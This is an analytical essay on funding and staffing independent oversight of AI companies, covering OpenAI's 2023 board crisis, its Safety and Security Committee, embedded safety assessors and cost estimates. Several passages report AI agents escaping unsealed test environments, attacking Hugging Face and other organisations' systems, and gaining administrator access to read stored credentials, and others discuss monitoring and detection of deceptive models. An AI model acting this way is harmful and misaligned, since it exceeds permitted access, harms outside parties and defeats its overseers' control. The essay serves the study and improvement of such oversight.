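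Sutskever also passed on things Murati had told him. She was his only source for a claim about why Altman had left his previous job, and she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he never asked Brockman about a claim that Brockman had effectively been fired from an earlier job. He recalled no discussion among the directors about speaking to several other people the memo named, and when asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

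One part of the memo, which directly concerned safety, accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the deployment safety board. Sutskever did not ask Kwon, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a release without a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts. The directors could have checked the most important fact, whether the model had been reviewed, by asking for the deployment safety board's records.

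OpenAI's lawyer drew out most of these answers, and her client stood to benefit if they made the directors look careless. But Sutskever did not defend the method, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called second-hand knowledge an invitation to investigate further.

The directors' fear of discovery probably made checking harder. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear, and he sent it to the independent directors in a self-deleting form. An outside lawyer who suddenly asked to interview five executives would have alerted Altman within hours. Permanent staff who asked for safety records every month could have made the same request without raising suspicion, so they would have suited the directors better than a law firm, at least in the early stages.

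The directors also had little help in judging the information they had. Lopatto reports from Toner's testimony that the directors did not give Altman and Brockman a chance to tell their side and did not consult the two men's personnel files. It is unclear what legal advice the board took. AIChief's *Still watching Tasha McCauley's deposition*, a brief summary of The Verge's coverage, describes the advice as apparently poor but leaves open whether the directors asked for any. The later review of the dismissal included interviews with advisers to the old board, so the directors had advisers of some kind.

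The directors clearly needed their own lawyer once their decision to remove Altman was public. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that allowing that could be consistent with the mission. Independent counsel could have told the directors how far the law supported her position, and perhaps helped them express it in a way that frightened employees less.

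Staff and counsel would very likely have given the directors better evidence, though that evidence might also have persuaded them to warn Altman instead of dismissing him.

But another of Sutskever's answers supports the sceptics. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A series of departures then changed the board's membership. At least for Sutskever, the obstacle during that year was a lack of votes. He called the eventual process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience, which a good lawyer could have helped with.

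### What WilmerHale found afterwards

The board that took over after Altman's return did commission a proper investigation. Its two new members, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It looked into the concerns people had raised with the old board and others it found itself.

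WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It said the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

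OpenAI did not publish the rest, so outsiders have not seen the documents or interviews and don't know which of Altman's statements WilmerHale checked or whether it found any false. A board can describe its loss of trust accurately and still be mistaken about the facts, so the published conclusions leave the central question open. On the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. They later complained in *The Economist* that the new board had given few specifics to justify its conclusion.

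Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

The review is good evidence that money and lawyers can get a board information. In about three months, a committee of two part-time directors obtained far more material than the previous directors had collected before their decision. But the committee also had advantages the old board lacked. Altman knew about the inquiry, so the investigators did not have to work in secret, and many employees cooperated.

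If the old directors had commissioned the same work in the summer of 2023, they would have had a much better basis for a decision by the autumn. They probably could not have kept Altman from finding out and organising against them. A smaller first stage, limited to the deployment safety board's records and Murati's own messages, might have taken a lawyer two or three weeks and attracted little attention.

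The public learned much less from the review. The new board had every fact it needed to publish a fuller account and chose not to. More staff or a bigger budget would not have changed that choice.

### Zico Kolter's two formal requests

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a more encouraging example. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. In many other cases, he said, its questions or requests for more data before the final review had delayed a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he also testified that the committee had met no pushback.

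The committee was part-time and had no staff, but its members knew enough to ask questions that the company could not answer immediately. The company delayed the release while it found the answers.

The requests worked because they came before a release, when the company has to present its results to the SSC. The committee therefore does not have to find out on its own that a model exists or guess when to make a request.

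It still has to choose its questions from the material it receives. Lopatto and Field (2026) report Kolter's testimony that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, in teams that cover subjects such as safeguards, catastrophic risks and the models' values. If they work full time, they supply

200 × 1,920 = 384,000 hours a year.

If the SSC's five members each work the average hours for a company director, they have 1,250 hours between them for all their duties, or one hour for about every 300 that the safety teams work. A committee with so little time can find gaps in the summary it receives but will rarely notice that a whole subject is missing.

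In the testimony that has been reported, Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the extra data showed. A delay could mean a week's wait for a missing chart or a month's wait for a new safeguard. The absence of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything very expensive.

The process for these reviews already works to some extent. A small technical staff would probably improve the questions and might add a few delays. Outside counsel would add little unless management refused a request, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it hasn't.

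### The warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The release reviews by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could not help much with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still internally testing the agents responsible. No release was pending, so nobody had to present results to the committee.

OpenAI did not realise its own models had carried out the attack until after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, about two months after employees noticed the first warning signs. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying related incidents had been "happening for a while".

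It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier incidents. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation into the attack, but that oversight comes after the attack. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose how it kept the committee informed and what the committee did in response.

In 2023 the directors believed that Altman was keeping information from them. In 2026 OpenAI itself had not connected the separate warning signs, so even completely honest executives could only have passed those signs on to the SSC in June, without explaining the danger. Anthropic and Meta missed such things too. They accidentally left models in environments that weren't sealed off, and those models also got into other organisations' systems.

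The cheapest remedy would be to require the company to report every containment failure to the SSC within a day, which would take almost no money and no new staff. But if such incidents had been happening for a while, the rule might produce several reports a week, most of them trivial, and five part-time members would soon stop reading them closely. Someone would have to sort the reports, notice when several described the same behaviour, and call the chair. Standing staff look clearly better for that task than the alternatives.

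Staff would have improved the odds of stopping the tests before the attack, but only if an investigator had been confident enough to contradict OpenAI's specialists and the committee had backed the investigator.

Outside lawyers would have been useful mainly after the attack, since no director is known to have suspected anything before it. With its own budget, the committee could have hired an outside expert to check whether OpenAI's monitors were running on the company's riskiest tests, but only if it had thought to do so beforehand.

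Another problem was publicly visible in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI promises in the framework to review it at least once a year, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that the company had not updated it for 17 months. The framework still described OpenAI as it was before the restructuring and did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, although OpenAI had by then put its forthcoming Astra model in that category for hacking. The company had announced in August, after the attack, that it would update the framework.

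OpenAI may have reviewed the document in the meantime and decided not to change it. If nobody reviewed it, the members of the SSC could have found out without test logs or confidential interviews. An assistant to track review dates would have helped if the members were too busy to check, but not if they knew and did nothing.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 the SSC received information without having to ask for it. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote to the committee a week after OpenAI dismissed them, and also sent the letter to two of the company's other safety and mission bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it examined the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also taken part in the investigation. The SSC was supposed to be overseeing that investigation, and the dismissals removed two people who knew it well.

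Korbak and colleagues used much of the letter to answer accusations. They denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also denied that their dealings with outside organisations went beyond their jobs, and said the company was still writing its rules on such contacts during the investigation. Wang had been able to see an executive's email because she had helped with recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access, that it hadn't, and that when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

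A company has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential designs and its executives' email, and OpenAI may have evidence that would make the dismissals look reasonable. The SSC has to decide whom to believe, or at least whether the dismissals are making employees afraid to report dangers.

The letter also recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, avoid developments that make models' reasoning harder to monitor, and publicly support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. The pilot that OpenAI began in November partly meets the first recommendation.

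Independent counsel would be more valuable in this episode than in any of the others. Several of the disputed facts should have left a record. The IT department's log would show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed, and the executive's messages would show how soon she reported the mistake. Korbak's correspondence with his managers would show what they had approved. A lawyer working for the SSC could read these files and interview both sides in two or three weeks. The PBC's lawyers are poorly placed to do it, because their client made the decision the committee would be examining.

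Such an inquiry might not get anyone's job back. The SSC's known powers concern safety and security, and a court would probably hesitate to treat an individual dismissal as a safety measure. The committee has a stronger case for requiring clear written rules on what employees may discuss with outside evaluators, since unclear rules could discourage them from reporting a danger. It could also ask a sample of the remaining safety staff, in confidence, whether the dismissals had changed what they were willing to say. An outside firm could do both for a tiny fraction of the Foundation's wealth, and the committee would not need to set up a permanent office first.

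## Whether advisers paid by the company can be independent of it

If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) hires a law firm to look into the three dismissals, the company may pay the firm. Most outside lawyers, auditors and laboratories earn their living from the organisations they examine. Directors cannot ensure an adviser's independence just by choosing it themselves, because its work can be influenced in other ways.

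Suppose the adviser is a laboratory that checks a new model before release. If management chooses the laboratory, it can pick one that rarely causes trouble. If it sets the scope, it can limit the tests to a chat window, where the model cannot reach an outside computer. If it approves the bills, it can query each item until the laboratory stops suggesting extra tests. If it can end the work, it can accept an interim report and stop the review the day before anyone is due to read the logs.

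Outsiders can often find out who hired an adviser. They seldom learn who narrowed the question or let an invoice sit for three months.

### Audit fees in a recession

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a listed company has had the legal power to hire the outside auditor and set its fee. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, tested whether the committee actually makes these decisions or the chief financial officer still does.

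The researchers studied the recession of 2008–09, when finance chiefs and audit committees had reason to disagree about audit fees. Finance chiefs wanted lower fees, which would raise profits, and a thinner audit would leave them more room to adjust the figures. Committees had reason to support higher fees, because struggling companies are more likely to fail or to manipulate their accounts. Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* reports that the researchers compared fees in 2006–07 with fees in 2008–09, using 9,214 annual observations of companies. To estimate who had more power, they ranked finance chiefs by tenure at the company and committees by their members' average tenure on the board, then divided each ranking into quarters.

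Beck and Mauldin found that fees fell by 4% overall. The reduction disappeared where the committee ranked two quartiles above the finance chief in power, and doubled where the reverse was true. Each side mainly influenced fees when the other was weak. The chief executive's tenure made no difference to the balance between them.

Length of service is a rough measure of power, and a lower fee doesn't prove that the auditor missed anything. But all these committees had the same legal authority, and the results still varied with who had served longer. A likely reason is that auditors work with the finance department every day and meet the committee only occasionally. Mauldin told Accounting Today that she doubted further legislation would help, because the law was already clear.

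The SSC should expect the same difficulty with any laboratory it hires. The laboratory's staff would deal mostly with OpenAI's engineers, and the two groups could agree to drop a test without anyone on the committee knowing. Requiring the laboratory by contract to report every change of scope to the SSC's chair would help.

### Pay consultants who work for the board

Consultants on executive pay have a reason to please the chief executive, who may buy other services from the same firm, such as running the pension plan. Kevin Murphy and Tatiana Sandino examined whether this conflict of interest affects pay in *Executive Pay and "Independent" Compensation Consultants* (2010), using disclosures by American and Canadian companies. In both countries, chief executives earned more where the consultant also sold the company other services. In Canada, pay was also higher where fees for other services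 were large compared with fees for pay advice.

Murphy and Sandino expected chief executives to earn less where the consultant worked for the board instead of management, but in the American companies they earned more. Boards may be more likely to hire their own consultant when pay is already high and they expect criticism, in which case the consultant didn't cause the high pay. Or some boards may want an expert to justify a figure they have already chosen.

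Brian Cadman, Mary Ellen Carter and Stephen Hillegeist, however, found no widespread evidence of higher pay where consultants had greater potential conflicts of interest. Their 2010 paper covered 755 large and medium-sized American companies in 2006.

In 2018, Jenny Chu, Jonathan Faasse and Raghavendra Rau offered a way to reconcile such results. They studied a 2009 SEC rule that made many companies disclose what they paid their pay consultants for other work. They concluded that responses to the rule distinguished companies that had probably used consultants to overpay executives from those that had used them to set pay sensibly. Averaging the two groups together could easily hide the difference.

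Setting pay is very different from judging AI safety, but the finding about boards' own consultants suggests that letting directors choose their advisers may not be enough to make the advice independent. A committee that wants to hear that a model is safe can choose a laboratory that will say so. The findings on other services are a good reason to avoid firms that also work for the public benefit corporation (PBC).

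### Five ways to pay

Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the organisation under oversight should pay for it "because the entity has all the money" (*OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure*, 2025). She said she had learned from mergers of nonprofit hospitals with for-profit ones that such combinations need oversight.

Horwitz's argument about who should bear the cost is hard to dispute as a matter of fairness. OpenAI's investors profit from its models, so it would be odd to make taxpayers or a charity with a few million dollars pay for checks on those models. But the argument leaves open who should decide how much to spend, and that depends on how the money reaches the overseers.

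| Design | Who sets the amount | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual request to management | Management | Management, every year |
| Sum fixed by the committee, as for audit committees | The committee | The board, by changing the committee's members |
| Irrevocable trust, as for Meta's Oversight Board | The company, when it pays in | Nobody, until the money runs out |
| Compulsory levy, as for the US audit regulator | The regulator, with the SEC's approval | The SEC or Congress |
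| Repayment of a public overseer, as in California's agreement with OpenAI | The attorney general, within reason | A court, if the costs are unreasonable |

Having a committee request its budget from management each year is the weakest design, even if management never refuses a request. Suppose a committee asks for $3 million and gets it, then halts a profitable release. The next year management offers $2 million and says that every department is making savings. Even if that is true, the committee's members will remember the cut the next time they consider a halt.

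Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to avoid this problem with its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its decisions to remove or keep users' posts. In 2019 the company committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays the board's members and staff. It expected the money to last about six years. Meta cannot take back money it has paid into the trust, so it could not punish an unwelcome decision by cancelling that year's salaries.

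The trust still needed more money, and Meta added $150 million in July 2022, less than three years after the first commitment. In April 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the Oversight Board was laying off staff. Nobody has shown that Meta used its funding to influence a decision, but people who hope for another payment have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A trust would remove that reason only if its investment income covered the board's expenses.

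An overseer funded by a mandatory levy does not have to ask companies for money. The law that strengthened audit committees also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and securities brokers must fund its budget, which was about $400 million in 2025. A listed company's fee depends mainly on its market value, and no company can lower its fee by complaining about an inspection.

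Such a regulator still depends on politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the audit regulator and given its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped that part. Thousands of listed companies share the audit regulator's cost, but a levy on AI developers would fall on far fewer. If four of them paid most of it, each would have a strong reason to lobby against the budget.

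Paragraph 20 of OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General gives the attorney general unusual freedom in choosing experts. The choice is at the attorney general's sole discretion, and OpenAI cannot dismiss the experts. The OpenAI Foundation must pay for them on receipt of an invoice, including administrative costs.

The Foundation has to pay only for reviews of transactions that require 21 days' notice, namely a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special voting rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general could therefore charge the Foundation for experts to study a headquarters move to Texas, but not for experts to study a model that breaks into other companies' computers. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI was not known to have proposed any such transaction as of September 2026,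 so the attorney general has probably never used the paragraph.

Extending it to serious safety incidents would take only a few words. Until then, the attorney general can investigate such incidents but has to find the money for experts elsewhere.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $200 billion

Horwitz spoke before the restructuring, which gave the nonprofit Foundation substantial wealth of its own. Its stake in the PBC was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and nearly $200 billion less than a year later. In March the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain criticised this as less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, when a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. That criticism is about grants, but the plan also shows that the Foundation can raise cash. An office for the SSC that cost $5 million a year would add half a percent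 to that budget, and the PBC's management would not need to approve it.

But nearly all of this wealth is PBC stock. If halting a release lowered the PBC's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, or 400 times the annual cost of running the office.

To earn the extra stock promised in its warrant, the Foundation needs the PBC's share price to rise tenfold within 15 years, or by an average of

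10^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 16.6% a year.

If a 90-day halt eliminated an entire quarter's growth, the PBC would need to grow by 10^(1/14.75) − 1 ≈ 16.9% a year for the rest of the period. So the warrant alone gives directors little reason to fear one halt. They would have much more reason to resist a policy that slowed every release for years, which the mission may require if the most worrying forecasts about AI are right.

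The Foundation could protect the office's budget by selling a small part of its stake and putting the proceeds into a trust that only the SSC could spend. If the trust earned 4% a year after inflation, supporting a $5 million office permanently would take

$5 million ÷ 0.04 = $125 million,

or about 0.06% of the Foundation's stake. The trust would hold ordinary bonds and shares in other companies, so a fall in OpenAI's value would not shrink the office. A single vote of the Foundation's board could set it up, preferably before the SSC next has a reason to annoy anyone.

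### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Some outsiders refuse payment altogether. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no money from Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the company's own use of AI. At 40 hours a week, that is

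2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours,

nearly as much as the SSC's five members would supply in a year at the average rate for company directors.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers wrote in the report that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say when they rested on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

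The arrangement allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had worked under stricter terms a few months earlier, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A company with that right can block an entire report, and readers might never learn that it existed. A right to redact is much less dangerous when the evaluator can tell readers how much was removed.

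### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The four organisations in OpenAI's November pilot have different tasks. All have considerably less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the clearest account of its terms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. The final report will list the requests OpenAI refused.

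Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would therefore not see its results on a model still in internal testing, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, sent six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, as described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If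 OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

This last condition would matter in the invented case if an engineer told Apollo that an editor had changed "cause unknown" to "under investigation". Apollo would then have to find the earlier draft or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. It might never meet the engineer, because OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation gets far. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that outsiders find their blind spots through interviews. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

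The worst dispute so far has been over scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's assignment. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI took the job to include only a single part of the training of a single model. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. The dispute is recent and OpenAI may see it differently, but no rule about payment would have prevented it.

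METR has more freedom within its own part of the pilot, although OpenAI chose the training run it will examine. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities for examining misbehaviour in that run, which is the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible sale that large could influence an assessor far more than a fee.

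Even assessors who take no money depend on the company to invite them back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce may be entirely frank in its first report, but it will be judging a company that will soon decide how much more access to give it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An assessor would then need renewal less often, though somebody would still need the power to stop the company from ending the arrangement.

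### Who gets the full report

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the SSC. It can raise concerns with the committee directly, and it can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee if it cannot settle it with its contact at the company. These terms help the SSC more than any payment rule would. The committee will be able to compare the full report with the public one and see what OpenAI removed, including anything about internal models.

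But the committee will receive answers to questions that OpenAI and Transluce agreed on. If a serious problem lies in an evaluation that OpenAI did not select, even an unredacted report may not mention it.

Anthropic's trustees could benefit from the same arrangement. If they have not received METR's unredacted report, they could ask Anthropic for it under their right to request information. Neither of the known grounds for refusal, expense and customer confidentiality, seems to apply. Anthropic's concern about rival developers would not justify keeping the report from four trustees who have a duty to the company's purpose.

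When the pilot ends, OpenAI's SSC could commission the 2027 assessment itself, choose which evaluations Transluce examines, and pay for the work from the Foundation's funds if Transluce were willing to accept the money. OpenAI would still screen the assessors for security risks, but it would need the committee's agreement to narrow the assignment partway through.

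## What board resources would cost and what they could damage

OpenAI takes in enough money in three hours to run a generous board office for a year. Suppose the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) hired 15 people at $500,000 each and set aside $2 million a year for outside lawyers and $3 million for technical experts. The bill would be

15 × $500,000 + $2 million + $3 million = $12.5 million a year.

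Every figure in that sum is an assumption, and 15 people is a large office for a committee of five. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, annual revenue would be $40 billion, and $12.5 million is about 0.03% of that.

### A budget with real prices

The assumed pay is probably too high for some of the staff and too low for others. Analysts and administrators might cost about $290,000 each, the middle of the range that the OpenAI Foundation advertised for a chief of staff. Technical investigators would cost much more, because OpenAI pays its own engineers partly in stock. Its share-based pay was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. If OpenAI had 10,000 employees,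 that would average $260,000 each for the quarter, or just over $1 million a year. The committee's investigators should not hold OpenAI stock, so the Foundation would have to replace some of it with cash. Replacing all of it would bring an investigator's pay to about $1.3 million a year, though some people would accept less for the sake of the mission.

The $2 million for lawyers would not cover a serious investigation. At an assumed average of $1,200 an hour, it buys about 1,700 hours, or less than one person's working year. WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal needed far more than that. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported the firm's selection on 8 December, and Fortune (2024) reported the result on 8 March, 13 weeks later. OpenAI gave no cost when it announced the findings. If eight people worked on the review full time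 at the same hourly rate, it cost

8 × 13 × 40 × $1,200 ≈ $5 million.

Companies suspected of bribing foreign officials have published what their investigations cost. The lawyer Homer Moyer collected figures up to 2013 in *Costs of FCPA Investigations*, for a directors' handbook on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the American law against such bribes. He reports that three companies of moderate size (Dun & Bradstreet, Nordion and Diebold) each spent between $18.8 million and $22.3 million, Stryker spent $75 million, and Avon spent more than $345 million. Walmart's costs passed $850 million by July 2017, according to the law firm Osler, although that total includes lawsuits and changes to its compliance programmes.

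Siemens, the German engineering group, had the most expensive investigation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2009) put the fees of its lawyers and forensic auditors at over $850 million, for work that included 1,750 interviews and covered operations in 34 countries. The magazine Treasury & Risk (2012) reported 1.5 million billable hours over two years. These figures imply an average of about $570 an hour, at prices from nearly 20 years ago.

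An AI incident should be cheaper to investigate than bribery on several continents, because most of the evidence is in one company's logs. A reserve of $20 million, refilled over five years, would cost $4 million a year and pay for one investigation the size of Dun & Bradstreet's. Moyer advises boards to agree on staffing and scope for the first stage and to know when to stop. The SSC could do this by releasing the reserve in stages of perhaps $3 million, with a vote before each one.

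The office also needs computing power and secure workstations. If one run of an AI agent costs $50, a check that repeats 400 runs costs $20,000, and $1 million a year pays for 50 such checks.

| Item | First estimate | Revised estimate | Basis for the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 technical investigators | $4.5 million | $11.7 million | $1.3 million each, to match OpenAI's stock pay |
| 6 other staff | $3.0 million | $1.7 million | $290,000 each, the middle of the Foundation's advertised range |
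| Outside counsel | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | Assumption |
| Technical experts | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | Assumption |
| Reserve for a major investigation | None | $4.0 million | One $20 million investigation every five years |
| Computing | None | $1.0 million | Assumption |
| Secure rooms, equipment and vetting | None | $1.0 million | Assumption |
| **Total** | **$12.5 million** | **$24.4 million** | |

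The revised total is still only about 0.06% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, but the office would not noticeably increase that loss. The office's cost alone is therefore not a good reason to oppose it.

### Why a tougher board may know less

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model mathematically what a chief executive tells the board. Directors both advise and monitor him, and he knows things about the business that they don't. He wants to tell them, because informed directors give better advice and he benefits when the company does well. But informed directors can also overrule him more easily, and he values being in control.

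A simplified version shows how the conflict works. Let A be what good advice is worth to the chief executive, L what he loses if the board overrules him, and p the extra chance that it will do so once it knows the facts. He tells the board only if

A > p × L.

Suppose A is 3 and L is 20. With a friendly board, p might be 10%, so his expected loss from telling the directors is 2. That is less than A, so he tells them. With a tougher board, p might be 25%, which raises the expected loss to 5, and he keeps quiet. The tougher directors would have used the information better, but they never receive it. Adams and Ferreira concluded that stockholders are sometimes better off with a board that is friendly to management.

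The result depends on the chief executive controlling what the board learns. Suppose the directors' staff can read the company's records and would find the same facts half the time, though too late for the board's advice to help him. Silence then reduces his risk of being overruled by only half as much, so it is worth 2.5 to him instead of 5. That is less than the 3 he would gain from advice, so he tells even the tough board. Staff with direct access can therefore find facts themselves and also make a chief executive more open.

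The argument also fails if the chief executive doesn't want the directors' advice, because then even a friendly board is told little. By Helen Toner's account, OpenAI's board was in roughly this position before November 2023. And it fails if executives have much to lose by withholding information, as they do when the SSC can hold up a release until it gets an answer.

Adams and Ferreira also considered companies with two boards, where the directors who monitor can be separate from those who advise. OpenAI has two boards, but nine people sit on both. An executive who asks one of them for advice about a problem is also informing someone who may later vote on a halt. The SSC's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, so executives probably have less reason to want his advice, and he has a greater need for records he can check without them.

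### Boards that monitored intensely

Olubunmi Faleye, Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash looked for this kind of damage in the S&P 1500, a share index of large, medium-sized and some smaller American companies, from 1998 to 2006. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the results in 2011, and *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) summarises the method and findings. The researchers called a board "monitoring intensive" if most of its independent directors served on at least two of the audit, pay and nominations committees.

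These boards were better at monitoring. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak results, and they awarded less pay beyond what the company's circumstances explained. Their companies' reported profits also depended less on discretionary accounting adjustments.

But the same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They invested less in research and development, had lower-quality patents, and had a lower market value relative to their assets. An early draft, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash's *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (2009), estimated the size of some of these effects from 10,636 annual observations of companies. The stock market's reaction to an acquisition was 1.5 percentage points worse. The loss of company value was about 2 points for companies with little need of directors' strategic advice and about 12 points for those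 with great need.

These results look discouraging for an AI company, which probably needs a lot of strategic advice. Faleye and colleagues had two explanations, and board staff would affect each differently. The first is that directors who take on more monitoring don't work more hours for the company, so they spend fewer on advice. Staff would help by taking over much of the reading. The second is that a chief executive who distrusts the board and sees it as unsupportive avoids risky research and chooses routine projects. An office of investigators could easily increase that distrust.

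The study also can't establish whether the monitoring caused the losses. Companies may put their directors on more committees because the business is already in trouble, and although the study adjusted for this, it was not an experiment. It also measured success partly by market value, which will fall if a board stops something profitable but dangerous, even though a mission director might count that decision as a success.

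### Leaks and delays

An office of 15 people would be a small addition to the thousands who work at OpenAI. But its nine investigators would have unusually broad access, which would make their accounts targets for spies and, after July 2026, for AI agents. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to internal systems during the Hugging Face incident and read hundreds of the company's stored credentials. An investigator's login that opened every team's test records would have been useful to those agents.

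Leaks can harm safety work as well as profits. Korbak and colleagues, who deny leaking the story about less monitorable model designs, say its publication undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs.

Having the staff work on site, logging everything they open and banning copying would reduce these risks. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, have already spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating how its agents had behaved. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

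However, anyone who reads an access log can work out what is under suspicion. If the investigators open an executive's messages, he could know within a day. The SSC's chair could hold the log and let OpenAI's security team see it only when an automatic alarm goes off. That would protect the investigation, but someone using a stolen login might have a few more hours before the team noticed.

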